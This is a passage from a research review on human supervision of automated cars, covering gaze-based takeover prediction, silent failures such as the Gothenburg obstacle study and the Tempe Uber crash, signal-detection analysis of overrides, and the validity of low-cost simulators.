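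Their basic model used only driver characteristics, such as age, experience and driving style. They then added measures of situation awareness and spare capacity, the difference between what drivers felt able to handle and what the takeover demanded. Both sets of measures combined gaze data with questionnaire answers. The table shows the average prediction errors.

| Prediction | Driver characteristics only | With situation awareness | With spare capacity | With both |
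|---|---|---|---|---|
| First look at the road | 0.53 s | 0.46 s | 0.54 s | 0.47 s |
| Button press to regain control | 0.50 s | 0.45 s | 0.48 s | 0.44 s |
| First deliberate input | 1.01 s | 0.95 s | 0.90 s | 0.88 s |

Situation awareness helped most in predicting how soon drivers would first look up, and the best single predictor was how often they had glanced at the road. It helped much less with takeover time, reducing the prediction error by under 6 per cent. Gaze may therefore be more useful for predicting how soon a driver will look up than how soon they will know what to do.

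The table probably overstates what a car could achieve. Participants filled in the questionnaire after each takeover, so a car would not have their answers when it issued the request. Some of the gaze measures, such as how soon a driver first looked at a mirror, also seem to come from the takeover itself. The average error is 0.88 seconds, but some errors are larger, and these matter more when they leave a slow driver too little time.

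Wan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, used eye-tracking data only from before the takeover request. Participants in a Level 3 simulator watched videos and answered questions, or read news and sent messages, until the car asked them to take over with 5 seconds' notice. The researchers combined pupil size, saccade duration and fixation duration in the 5 seconds before the request into a single score. People with higher scores tended to respond faster. A model that used the score, the driver's age, sex and experience, the task and the scenario predicted the correct class of reaction time in 82 per cent of test trials.

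The 82 per cent figure comes from a very small test. The experiment produced 168 trials from 42 people, and Wan and colleagues analysed 108 trials from 27 of them. They kept a random fifth of these, about 22 trials, for testing, so 82 per cent means 18 correct answers. If the trials were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 61 to 93 per cent. The next-best model got 16 right. The random split could also have put the same person's trials in both the training and test data, as may have happened with Zhou's model of situation awareness.

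Wan and colleagues also removed trials with incomplete recordings, lost signals or "abnormal experimental responses". They say they based this on data quality, not takeover performance, but the two may be related. A driver who slumps in the seat or keeps moving their head is harder to track and might also be slower to take over. The 108 trials amount to exactly four from each of the 27 people, so one bad recording may have been enough to remove someone entirely. The result therefore applies to the 64 per cent of participants whose eyes the system could track throughout. A real car would need a way to handle the other 36 per cent, such as giving them more time by default.

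The score is also a doubtful measure of awareness of the road, since participants had a task to look at during those 5 seconds. If the published durations are in seconds, the average saccades lasted between 0.14 and 0.43 seconds, longer than the fixations and far longer than real saccades. The outcome was a press of a "takeover" button on a touchscreen, which does not measure how well anyone drove afterwards. Wan and colleagues call the score a proxy and the relationship predictive rather than causal.

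For now, simpler observations might be more useful to a car than measurements of saccades. A camera can detect a phone in the driver's hand, which is one of the strongest known causes of a slow takeover.

### Can requests or training change where drivers look?

A takeover request can indicate where to look as well as when to drive. In *Guiding drivers’ attention to the right place at the right time*, Arabian, Goodridge and colleagues tested this on 48 people with a desktop simulator and a gaming wheel. After a few seconds of Level 2 driving, the screen went grey. Participants heard a voice say "left", "right" or "look", and the road reappeared with a stationary car 3 seconds ahead and a lorry overtaking on one side. They had to steer into the free lane. In some drives the spoken direction pointed to the free lane, and in others it pointed to the lorry.

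Drivers looked in a direction sooner when the voice named it. They first looked in the free-lane mirror after 0.60 seconds when the voice named the free lane, and after 0.73 seconds when it said "look". For the lorry, the times were 0.53 and 0.58 seconds. But drivers were less likely to check the mirrors at all.

| Warning | Checked the mirror on the lorry's side | Checked the mirror on the free side |
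|---|---|---|
| "Look" | 24.5% | 22.7% |
| Direction of the lorry | 11.3% | 8.5% |
| Direction of the free lane | 4.4% | 14.7% |

Skipping the mirrors saves time if the lane the car recommends is free. In this experiment it always was, and participants had dozens of trials to learn that. On the road, a car might fail to detect a motorcycle in the lane it recommends, and few of these drivers would have seen it in the mirror.

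*Guiding Drivers’ Visual Attention during Transition from Vehicle Automation* (Arabian, 2026) reports that directional warnings also led to faster and more accurate steering, with less sideways acceleration. Zhang and colleagues had found that directional requests had almost no effect on takeover time in earlier studies. The results may differ because Arabian's 3-second deadline left drivers little time to search for the free lane.

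How the car presents the direction also affects where drivers look. The meta-analysis *Effects of directional takeover request interfaces on drivers’ gaze behaviour* found that directional requests guided gaze towards hazards, but that showing the direction on a display also made drivers look at the display more often and for longer. A spoken direction doesn't require them to look at a display. The effects on mirror checks and looks at the road varied with the design.

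Training can also speed up takeovers. Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving*, divided 48 new drivers into three groups of 16. The first group learned only how to use the system. The second also learned about its limits, the effects of distraction and drivers' legal responsibilities. The third had the same lessons as the second, then rehearsed takeovers in the simulator four times, with feedback. All the drivers then did mental arithmetic or a memory task on a screen while the car drove, and had 6 or 10 seconds to take over.

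Both groups with the extra lessons looked at the road about 0.7 seconds sooner than the first group and switched off the automation about 0.8 seconds sooner. Rehearsal did not make people any faster, but only the group that rehearsed kept significantly closer to the middle of the lane than the first group, by 11 centimetres on average.

Part of the benefit may have come from what drivers did before the request. The group that rehearsed spent 23 percentage points less of that time looking at the task screen than the first group, and completed fewer sums. They looked more at the road and roadside, and slightly more in the mirrors. Drivers who are already watching the road have less to catch up on when the request comes, which makes them safer. But they were also partly supervising a Level 3 car, which is supposed to let them do something else.

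## Do people step in when nothing warns them?

A driver who hears a takeover request knows that they need to take over, and roughly how soon. In a silent failure, the driver has to notice the error, judge that the car will not correct it, and act in time. Supervising differs from ordinary driving because it requires that judgement. A driver whose Level 2 car has slowed down behind other vehicles all morning has little reason to brake just because another vehicle is ahead.

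### Hitting an obstacle in plain view

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor and colleagues, 2018) tested whether drivers step in when nothing warns them, on a track near Gothenburg. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed two of those experiments, with 76 participants, and used video to time what each driver did.

Participants sat at the wheel of a Volvo that seemed to drive itself. A safety driver in the back seat actually drove it, a technique called Wizard of Oz. For 30 minutes the Volvo followed a robot-controlled car at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic. Beforehand, 16 participants read instructions and the other 60 received classroom training. Both groups learned that they had to supervise throughout and steer or brake whenever necessary, for example if there was an object in the lane.

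A test leader watched the drivers on video and triggered a reminder if they looked away too long or too often. The reminder began as a message on the instrument panel, such as "Stay attentive! Look ahead", and became more insistent if the driver ignored it. Thirty of the drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel, and got a reminder if they let go for more than five seconds.

The obstacle was a rubbish bag or an inflatable car. Drivers could first see it from 206 metres away, about 11 seconds before they would reach it. The car in front then hid it for several seconds before swerving out of the lane, which left about 3 seconds. The Volvo did not brake or give a warning. (Pipkorn and colleagues call this a declared limitation, not a silent failure, because the instructions covered it. For the driver the task is the same.)

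Twenty-one of the 76 drivers hit the obstacle.

| Group | Drivers who crashed |
|---|---|
| Had to keep hands on the wheel | 9 of 30 |
| Could take hands off the wheel | 12 of 46 |
| Obstacle was an inflatable car | 8 of 30 |
| Obstacle was a rubbish bag | 13 of 46 |
| High trust that the car would handle the obstacle | 21 of 46 |
| Medium or low trust | 0 of 30 |

All but one of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. Of the drivers who crashed, none braked, about half never steered, and about a third never touched the wheel. In a follow-up by Gustavsson and colleagues, 95 per cent of the drivers who crashed said that, despite the instructions, they had expected the car to act, and 77 per cent said they had not realised they needed to act, or had realised too late.

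The timing supports their account. High-trust and low-trust drivers both showed surprise about 7.5 seconds before reaching the obstacle, for example by changing expression or stretching to see better. But the typical low-trust driver began steering 1.9 seconds before reaching it, while the typical high-trust driver began only 1.1 seconds before, when the car was about 21 metres away at 70 km/h. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that people notice an approaching object partly by how fast it grows in their view, and that drivers who expect the car to brake tolerate more of this growth before they act.

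The link with trust is weaker evidence than it looks in the table. Participants rated their trust after the event, and someone who had just driven into a rubbish bag may have explained it to themselves as trust in the car. Twenty-five of the 46 high-trust drivers avoided the obstacle, so trust cannot be the whole explanation. Drivers may also have waited longer than they would on a real road because they knew they were in a study on a test track.

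Keeping hands on the wheel did not make drivers steer sooner. Pipkorn and colleagues think it might still help in other failures, such as a sudden swerve, where a driver holding the wheel may counter-steer by reflex.

Gaze earlier in the drive partly distinguished the drivers who crashed from the others, but gaze at the critical moment did not. Tivesten and colleagues found that 70 per cent of those who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road during the previous half hour. Crashing was also associated with slow responses to the reminders and with an unusually high concentration of gaze on the road centre, which would count as good monitoring in many studies.

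### The same obstacle with a warning

*It's about time!* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza, 2022) repeated the scenario with 48 Volvo employees, and nobody crashed. Thirty-three of them rode in a car that let them read or use a phone and then issued a takeover request 9 or 18 seconds before the obstacle. Seventeen of the 33 were looking at another task when the request came. On average they switched off the automation within 4 to 5 seconds, which was before the car in front swerved, even with the 9-second request.

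The other 15 used adaptive cruise control, which left the steering to them. They received no takeover request, yet they all avoided the obstacle, and all said they had seen it before the car in front moved aside. They didn't need a warning because they already knew that steering around obstacles was their job. A driver who has been reading can learn from a takeover request that steering is now their job.

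The difference between 21 crashes among 76 drivers and none among 48 is too large to be due to chance. However, Volvo employees may differ from the earlier participants, and with only 48 drivers, the true crash rate could be as high as about 6 per cent.

### Silent failures in simulators

In simulators, people can be very good at catching silent failures. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which an automated car drove round a bend for 15 seconds at a time. At some point its steering developed a constant error and the car began to drift. Participants pulled a paddle behind the wheel to take over. When they had no other task, every takeover came before the car reached the edge of the lane. Across all conditions, the car left the road in only 0.25 per cent of trials.

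Drivers used much of the time they had, taking about 0.64 seconds longer to respond for each extra second before the car would have left the road. In the fitted model, if the car would leave the road after 4.7 seconds, the average driver takes over after 2.7 seconds, with 2 seconds to spare. When drivers also had to listen for target letters and count them, they had about 0.1 seconds less to spare and turned the wheel about 12 per cent less for the same degree of danger.

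Variation within each person's responses accounted for about 61 per cent of the variability in the model's predictions, and differences between people accounted for about 35 per cent. A company therefore could not make supervision safe just by choosing the quickest supervisors, because they would sometimes respond slowly too.

Drivers did not take over in about 14 per cent of trials. In some of these, the drift was so slight that the trial ended before the driver had much reason to act, so not all of them were failures to notice. More importantly, every trial included a steering error, so participants knew to look for one. The results show how well people detect failures they expect, but ordinary drivers may go for months without a failure.

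Other simulator studies have the same limitation. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) tested 24 people wearing VR headsets in CARLA, the simulator on which DReyeVR is built. In each of eight automated trials, the car was on course to hit a motorcyclist while overtaking. Participants knew from the instructions that the automation might cause collisions, and it failed about every two minutes, so they had no time to become complacent.

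Comparisons with manual driving are more informative, because the driver expects the same number of hazards either way. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* reports that drivers in a simulator made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later, and closer to a collision, when the car was driving. Automation had no consistent effect on when they first looked at the hazard. The one significant difference was in an event in which no hazard developed, and the paper describes it as probably a fluke. Most of the delay therefore seems to come after drivers look at the hazard, as it did on the test track.

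Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues found a similar delay in braking. According to Pipkorn and colleagues, drivers whose adaptive cruise control failed without warning braked later than drivers with plain cruise control, which never brakes for the car in front.

If drivers delay because they expect the car to act, showing them what it has detected and what it is about to do should help. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Awareness to Intent* with 48 drivers, who each faced six silent failures. One display, projected onto the view ahead, drew boxes around the objects the car had detected, so a pedestrian it had missed had no box. Another drew the car's planned path, which might run through the pedestrian. A third showed both, and a comparison group had no display.

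The boxes improved drivers' situation awareness the most, and better awareness was associated with better takeovers. Showing the planned path raised trust the most, but the Gothenburg evidence suggests that more trust may not be a benefit in a car that can fail without warning. The boxes also require drivers to notice when one is missing, which is probably harder on a crowded street than in a scene with one obvious pedestrian.

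### Three causes of a missing override

A driver may fail to step in because they did not look, looked but did not notice the hazard, or noticed it and expected the car to handle it. These causes need different remedies, but gaze data can clearly identify only the first.

| Cause | Gaze record | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Not looking | Gaze elsewhere while there was still time to act | Video of what the driver was looking at instead |
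| Looking without perceiving | Gaze on the hazard | No sign of surprise; the driver cannot recall the hazard |
| Expecting the car to cope | Gaze on the hazard, often for several seconds | Early surprise but late steering; the driver recalls the hazard and says the car should have braked |

The operator supervising an automated car was not watching the road before a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data and cameras. Uber was testing an automated driving system in a modified Volvo, with one operator at the wheel. At 9:58 p.m., the car had been driving itself for 19 minutes and was travelling at 45 mph (72 km/h) when a woman pushing a bicycle began to cross the road ahead.

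| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 s | The operator looks down towards a phone that is streaming a television show |
| 5.6 s | The system detects the pedestrian, but first classifies her as a vehicle |
| 1.2 s | The system determines that a collision is imminent |
| About 1 s | The operator looks up |
| 0.02 s | The operator starts to steer |

The pedestrian died. The system had tracked her throughout, and its classifications of her included unknown object and bicyclist, but it never predicted her path correctly. Once it could no longer avoid the collision, it was designed to leave the response to the operator rather than use emergency braking only to reduce the impact.

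Under the same reaction and braking assumptions as before, a driver at 45 mph has to notice a pedestrian about 2.9 seconds before reaching them to stop in time. The operator looked up roughly two seconds too late. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

The National Transportation Safety Board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash, but also criticised Uber at length. The company had switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them, and had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. A camera filmed the operator's glances away from the road throughout the trip. Uber could have used such recordings to check whether operators were paying attention, but rarely did. After the crash, it brought back the second operator and began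 monitoring attention in real time.

Looking without perceiving is harder to establish. Psychologists use the term inattentional blindness for failing to see something in plain view because one's attention is on something else. A driver rehearsing a difficult phone call may look at a stationary lorry and not take it in. This may have happened to some of the Gothenburg drivers. Among those with high trust, drivers who crashed tended to show surprise later than those who avoided a crash, but the difference was not significant after Pipkorn and colleagues corrected for the number of tests.

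Asking drivers afterwards can help explain their responses. In the 2022 experiment, Pipkorn and colleagues asked participants whether they had seen the obstacle before the car in front moved, and whether they had realised they had to act. A driver who answers no to both may not have perceived the obstacle in time. One who saw it but did not realise they had to act was probably relying on the car. A near-crash may distort drivers' memories, so their answers are most convincing when the video supports them.

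Attention warnings can bring a driver's eyes back to the road, but they will not go off if the driver is already looking at the obstacle and waiting for the car to brake.

### Override as signal detection

Signal detection theory is a way of analysing decisions based on uncertain evidence. It sorts decisions about whether to override the car into four outcomes. Stepping in when the car is failing is a hit, and not stepping in is a miss. Stepping in when the car would have handled the situation is a false alarm, and leaving it alone is a correct rejection. An override that comes too late to help counts as a miss.

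Suppose a driver supervises a car through 1,000 situations and it fails in 10 of them. The driver catches 80 per cent of the failures and steps in needlessly in 5 per cent of the other situations. That gives 8 hits and 990 × 0.05 = 49.5 false alarms, so only 8 of 57.5 overrides, or about 14 per cent, were needed. In general, if p is the share of situations in which the car fails, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate,

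share of overrides needed = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F).

If the car failed in 100 of the 1,000 situations instead, 64 per cent of the same driver's overrides would be needed. That share is higher only because there are more failures to catch, since the driver is no better at judging the car.

The theory separates how well a driver can tell failures from normal driving (sensitivity) from how much evidence they want before stepping in (the threshold). Only the threshold changes in the next table. The table assumes that the strength of the evidence follows a bell curve in normal driving, and a second bell curve of the same width but with a higher centre when the car is failing.

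| Threshold | Failures caught | Failures missed | Needless overrides | Share of overrides needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.5 | 0.5 | 198 | 5% |
| Medium | 8 | 2 | 49.5 | 14% |
| High | 5.6 | 4.4 | 9.9 | 36% |

The driver with the high threshold has the highest share of overrides that were needed, but also misses almost half the failures. A company that scored its supervisors by that share would reward them for stepping in too rarely.

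Where should the threshold be? Let q be the probability that the car is failing, given what the driver can see. If a miss costs M and a needless override costs C, stepping in is worthwhile when qM is greater than (1 − q)C, or

q > C / (C + M).

If missing a failure is 99 times as bad as overriding needlessly, the driver should step in whenever the chance of failure is above 1 per cent.

Rarity matters because it changes q. Suppose the driver sees the car continue towards a stationary van without slowing, and this is 20 times as likely when the car is failing as when it is about to brake. If the car fails in 1 situation in 100, the chance that it is failing now is 20 / (20 + 99), or 17 per cent, and the driver should brake. If it fails in 1 in 10,000, the chance is only 0.2 per cent, and the same driver should wait for stronger evidence. But at 70 km/h, the car gets 19 metres closer to the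 van each second the driver waits. Making the car more reliable can therefore make its remaining failures harder to catch, even for a driver who watches the road and reasons well.

This also helps to explain why the experiments disagree. The Gothenburg drivers had watched the car drive properly for half an hour, which would have raised their thresholds for taking over. In the 2020 experiment by Mole and colleagues, every trial contained a steering error. Drivers caught nearly all of the errors, but in 2.5 per cent of trials they took over before the error began.

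Drivers also need to be surer before they step in when doing so is risky or takes effort. Braking in dense traffic may get the car hit from behind, so a driver may wait. The effort of overriding the automation depends partly on the steering design. George and colleagues compared a design in which the driver and the automation both push on the wheel with one in which the automation gives way completely to a twist of more than 0.2 newton metres. At the rim of an ordinary wheel, that is about the weight of a small apple. Participants felt less in control when the car resisted their steering. The lighter design makes it easy to step in, but accidental overrides are more likely.

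### Needless overrides

Accidental overrides happen in real cars. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, one Tesla driver said it was hard "to sometimes not accidentally disengage Autopilot" while moving the wheel to show that their hands were on it. Responding to a check meant to keep drivers involved can therefore switch off the system they are supervising. This could be dangerous if they don't notice immediately that they have to steer.

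A deliberate override can also be needless, and the fatal crash in Katy shows how much harm one can do. Most needless overrides probably do far less harm, such as jolting the passengers or frightening the driver behind. But drivers who keep stepping in may eventually stop using the automation. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest designing cars so that people trust them little enough to respond in time, but acknowledge that people who trust the system too little will not use it. In the table above, the driver with the low threshold steps in about once every five situations, and might find it less tiring to drive without the automation.

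Researchers cannot always tell which overrides are needless. In *Under pressure*, a simulator experiment, six drivers took control after the car's turn signals silently stopped working, and nine did so after a failure that the car made obvious. The difference was not significant, and nobody took control when nothing had failed. At least 32 people took part, so most left the car alone after the silent failure. Researchers could count that as a miss, because other road users could no longer tell when the car was about to turn, or as a correct rejection, because the car was still steering and braking normally. Experimenters have to decide which failures call for an override before seeing who steps in, or the hit rate will depend on how the drivers behaved.

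## Do results from a low-cost simulator hold on the road?

Nearly all published takeover times come from simulators, so a car maker who wants to use them needs to know whether they apply to real cars. A simulator has absolute validity for a measure if it gives the same numbers as real driving, and relative validity if it shows an effect in the same direction but with different numbers.

Suppose reading a magazine lengthens the average takeover from 4.5 to 6 seconds in a simulator. If the times are the same in a real car, the simulator has absolute validity here. If the times in the car are 3 and 4 seconds, it has only relative validity. A designer could still learn from the simulator that reading slows drivers down, but would overestimate the average takeover time while reading by 2 seconds.

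The same type of simulator may be valid for one measure and misleading for another. Arutyunova and colleagues found the same links between driving experience and gaze entropy in a simulator and on real roads, which is evidence of relative validity. In Vasta and Biondi's meta-analysis, simulator and road studies gave similar results for looking away but not for non-driving tasks.

### A direct comparison of takeovers

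*Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* (Eriksson, 2017) compared takeovers in a simulator with takeovers on the road. Twenty-six people sat in a stationary Jaguar in front of a projected motorway, and 12 others drove a Tesla on two English motorways. Every 30 to 45 seconds, a voice asked them to take control or told them that automation was available. They were to switch only when they felt it was safe. The table shows the median times for people who had no other task.

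| Change of control | Simulator | Road |
|---|---|---|
| From the automation to the driver | 4.56 s | 3.08 s |
| From the driver to the automation | 4.20 s | 3.18 s |

Drivers took about 1.5 seconds longer to take control in the simulator than in the Tesla, so the simulator did not have absolute validity. Eriksson attributes most of the difference to the driving environment, partly because a real road feels riskier. But people in the simulator had to press a button on a touchscreen, while those in the Tesla could push a stalk, brake or steer. The Tesla drivers also had extra driver training and previous experience with driver-assistance systems.

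Eriksson nevertheless argues that a correlation of 0.97 between takeover times in the simulator and on the road is strong evidence of relative validity. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Eriksson sorted both sets of times from shortest to longest before correlating them, and any two sorted lists rise together. Suppose four people take 3, 4, 5 and 8 seconds in a simulator, and four matched people take 6, 4, 3 and 2 seconds on the road. The correlation between matched people is −0.90, but after sorting both lists it is 0.99. A high correlation between sorted lists shows only that the two distributions have a similar shape, in this case with a long tail of slow responses.

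Testing relative validity requires making the same comparison in the simulator and on the road. Reading a magazine added about 1.5 seconds to takeovers in Eriksson's simulator, but the road trial had no reading condition. The table does allow a comparison between the time people took to take control and the time they took to give it up. Taking control was slightly slower than giving it up in the simulator and slightly faster on the road. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they don't support relative validity.

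### Does a more realistic simulator give more valid results?

In *Systematic review of driving simulator validation studies*, Wynne, Beanland and Salmon (2019) reviewed 44 studies that compared simulators directly with real driving. They report that the simulator achieved absolute or relative validity in about half of the studies, while a third produced results that were not valid.

Their review also introduced a score for fidelity, or how closely a simulator resembles a real car. Silvera and colleagues used it to give DReyeVR 9 out of 15. It got 1 point for motion, because it has no moving platform, 5 for its view of more than 270 degrees, and 3 for its arcade seat and steering wheel. They gave 6 points to a similar set-up with flat screens, 11 to a stationary car cab surrounded by projected images, and 15 to a simulator whose platform moves in every direction.

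Five points for the view seems generous, because a driver in a headset can look in any direction but sees less at any one moment than they would without it. DReyeVR's score also doesn't depend on its frame rate or on whether the simulated traffic behaves realistically, although either might matter more than the seat.

Fidelity is also a poor guide to validity, and Wynne and colleagues call the relationship "not straightforward". In the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, fidelity did not significantly predict takeover time, which averaged 2.67 seconds in low-fidelity simulators, 2.84 in medium-fidelity ones and 2.57 in high-fidelity ones. This is only mildly reassuring for laboratories with cheap equipment, because simulators that agree with each other could all differ from the road in the same way. The participants differed too, because universities with cheap simulators mostly test students,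 while companies with expensive ones tend to recruit middle-aged drivers.

One plausible explanation is that a simulator only has to reproduce the cues drivers use for the task being studied. Researchers studying mirror checks need working mirrors and a wide view, while those studying how soon drivers notice a car drifting sideways may need a seat that moves.

### Why simple experiments go with fast takeovers

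*Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* (2021) seems at first to contradict this. Soares, Lobo and colleagues collected 150 average takeover times from 36 papers and used a clustering algorithm to sort them into four groups, each with similar experimental conditions.

| Main type of simulator in the group | No non-driving task | No takeover request | Mean takeover time | Mean crash rate |
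|---|---|---|---|---|
| High fidelity, usually with a compulsory task | 6% | 2% | 2.54 s | 15.4% |
| High fidelity, more often without a task | 32% | 21% | 2.64 s | 1.7% |
| Low fidelity | 53% | 73% | 1.55 s | 0% |
| Medium fidelity, with long time budgets | 29% | 0% | 3.18 s | Not reported |

The group with mostly low-fidelity simulators had the shortest takeover times and no crashes. But it also had the most experiments without a non-driving task, and drivers with nothing else to do were probably already watching the road. Most of its experiments also had no takeover request, and in those, takeover time started when the danger became visible. The clustering cannot separate the simulator's effect from these differences, and Soares and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for such confounding.

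Other details also weaken the link with cheap simulators. The published percentages imply that 11 of the 20 averages from low-fidelity simulators are in the other three groups. The crash rate of zero comes from only four experimental conditions. Soares and colleagues' low-fidelity simulators used ordinary monitors, so results from them do not directly apply to VR. To find out whether cheap equipment changes takeover times, researchers would need to give similar people the same task in cheap and expensive simulators.

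### Why test drivers on real roads seem so fast

California requires companies that test automated cars on its roads to have a human back-up driver and to report disengagements, in which control passes from the automation to the driver. Favarò, Eurich and Nader (2018), in *Autonomous vehicles’ disengagements*, analysed the reports for 2014 to 2017 and called the data fragmented. Companies initially had to state how long drivers took to resume control, according to *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* (2019). Google reported an average of 0.84 seconds over 272 events, a figure Eriksson cites. The average in Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis, whose data come almost entirely from simulators, is more than three times as long.

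Differences between the drivers could explain at least part of why takeover times were about three times as long in simulators as in Google's road tests. Google's drivers were professionals whose job was to watch a prototype they expected to fail. Most participants in simulator studies have little experience of automated driving, and many are playing a game or reading when the request to take over comes.

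The two figures also probably measure different things. Drivers started more than 80 per cent of the disengagements in California between 2014 and 2019, either because they felt uncomfortable with what the car was doing or as a precaution, according to DEKRA's *Many causes for disengagement from highly automated driving*. The car hadn't asked these drivers to take over, so there was no request from which to start timing. If a company timed only the driver's final movement, it would leave out noticing the problem and deciding to act, which take up much of a takeover. Ordinary drivers need about 1 second to respond to a sudden event even when driving manually, Eriksson notes, so 0.84 seconds is suspiciously short for the whole process.

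Differences in how reaction time is defined can alone produce gaps of this size. *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Favaro, Eurich and colleagues, 2019) lists an experiment in which drivers who had been reading took about 1.4 seconds to look at the road and between 5.7 and 7.8 seconds to put their hands on the wheel.

We also can't learn much about the worst cases from a short average reaction time. The operator in the Tempe crash, who reacted far too late, was a test driver too.

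### How a headset differs from a screen, a cab and a car

People concentrate better and feel more immersed when they drive in VR than in front of a flat screen, according to research cited by Silvera and colleagues, but they may still drive differently than they would in a car. Silvera and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a VR simulator reproduced effects on hazard perception found in an expensive simulator with a car cab. That is better evidence for using VR to study how drivers respond to hazards, but it still compares one simulator with another. Large, Pampel and colleagues (2023) explain in *A validation study of a fixed‐based, medium fidelity driving simulator* that few studies compare distraction in simulators and on real roads because distracting someone who is driving is dangerous.

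A headset may also change how people look around. Because it narrows their view, drivers may have to turn their heads to see a mirror they could otherwise see by moving only their eyes, and the headset's weight makes each turn harder. They might therefore check the mirrors less often than in a car, or for longer each time. This matters less when researchers compare two takeover requests, because participants wear the headset for both. It could still distort the comparison if only one request makes people turn their heads.

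The lack of motion in a fixed simulator is likely to affect steering and braking more than gaze. When a driver brakes at 7 m/s² in a real car, they press against the seat belt with a force of about 70 per cent of their weight. They don't feel this force in a seat that does not move, so they may brake harder than they mean to. They also cannot feel the car start to slide or drift.

Favaro and colleagues' experiment shows how researchers can partly allow for a simulator's lack of motion. Forty people took over driving in a curve, in a stationary BMW surrounded by projected scenery. The car unintentionally left its lane in 69 per cent of cases, yet all but one participant described their takeover as successful. The lack of motion might have contributed to both results. But Favaro and colleagues also recorded manual driving in the same simulator, and found that driving after a takeover differed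 more from manual driving at 65 mph than at 55 mph. This comparison is more informative than the 69 per cent figure because the lack of motion affected manual driving too.

Simulator sickness, which people can get when they see motion they do not feel, is a particular concern for studies of monitoring because these often need long drives, which give sickness more time to develop. Suppose 10 of 50 participants feel sick and stop early, and people who look around a lot are the most likely to feel sick. The remaining 40 would then check their mirrors less than typical drivers do. A participant who feels queasy but carries on may stare straight ahead, which would raise their share of gaze on the road centre and look like good monitoring. Researchers should ask about sickness and report how many people dropped out of each condition.

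Talsma, Hassanain and colleagues (2023) point out in *Validation of a moving base driving simulator for motion sickness research* that people who do other things in automated cars are likely to get carsick more often, so some sickness in a simulator is realistic. But a passenger reading in a real car feels motion they don't see, the reverse of what happens in a headset.

### Danger, time and surprise

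Nobody gets hurt in a simulated crash, even in an expensive simulator. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people who perceive little risk may take over more slowly, which would fit the slower times in Eriksson's simulator. Researchers can add a financial penalty, as Ebinger and colleagues did, but the risk of losing money is not much like the risk of being killed.

Simulators also cannot show how much a driver watches the road after a year without a failure, because no laboratory could keep people in a headset for long enough. The five commutes in Nkusi and colleagues' experiment lasted about two hours in total, whereas someone who commutes for 50 minutes a day spends about 200 hours a year in the car.

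Participants also usually suspect that something will go wrong. Favaro and colleagues told theirs that the automation might disengage. Zhang and colleagues found that people took over about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request. Expectation can also affect gaze. In an experiment by DeGuzman and colleagues, described by Soares and colleagues, drivers who faced a known limit of the system looked at the road more before the failure and took over sooner than drivers who faced an unforeseen malfunction.

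Drivers may take over more slowly in a simulator than on the road because they feel little risk, while expecting a failure makes them respond faster than they would on the road. The balance between these effects probably differs between experiments, so researchers can't convert simulator times into road times by adding or subtracting a fixed number of seconds.

Researchers can make participants less likely to expect a failure by giving each person only one, late in the drive, and telling them beforehand that the study is about something else, such as comfort. But one failure per person provides little data. If 6 of 24 people miss it, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 10 to 47 per cent. If 60 of 240 people miss it, the interval runs from about 20 to 31 per cent. Cheap simulators make it easier for several laboratories to run the same experiment and pool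 their results. Pooling would make the estimate more precise, but it would not increase the participants' sense of danger.

### Which claims can a cheap simulator support?

A cheap simulator can show whether someone was looking at the road or at a screen, and whether a change to the car's design shifts their gaze in that simulator. It also works well for measuring the order in which people look, move their hands and steer. The direction of a large effect is reasonably likely to carry over to the road when the cause is physical. For example, a driver holding a phone has to put it down in a real car too. Small differences between two warnings are much less certain to carry over, especially if only students took part.

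A low-cost simulator cannot establish how many seconds a Level 3 car should give its driver, how often Level 2 drivers will miss a rare silent failure, or whether gaze warnings still work after a year. It is also poorly suited to judging how smoothly people steer or brake, because drivers cannot feel the car move.

Some of these questions require real roads, but road studies have gaps too. *Drivers’ Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System* (Rydström, Mullaart and colleagues, 2023) used the Wizard of Oz method, like the Gothenburg experiments, to study takeovers in real traffic, but only ones that were not urgent. For dangerous takeovers, researchers have to rely on simulators, test tracks and records of real crashes.

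If a new takeover request gets drivers to take over one second faster in DReyeVR, it is worth testing on a track, but a car maker should not shorten the time budget by a second based on that result.

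## Does gaze show whether people check an AI system's advice?

A driver supervising a car can see on the road both what the car is doing and whether it is a mistake. People who get advice from an AI system usually have to look in two places, at the recommendation and at the evidence for or against it. A doctor, for example, might read a suggested dose on one screen and the patient's blood pressure on another. (AI agents, which act instead of advising, raise further problems.)

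Checking advice means examining the evidence closely enough to find out whether the advice is wrong, so the main areas of interest are the advice and the evidence. On a desktop screen, it is fairly easy to record which of the two someone looks at, because at a distance of 60 centimetres an error of one degree moves the measured gaze point by only about 1 centimetre. It is much harder to tell what a look at the advice means.

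### Checking an alarm

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RelEYEance*, studied people who monitored drones using alarms suggested by an AI system. Verifying every alarm thoroughly slows people's responses, but if they never verify alarms, they will act on false ones. Wu and colleagues call a suitable balance between speed and verification "appropriate reliance".

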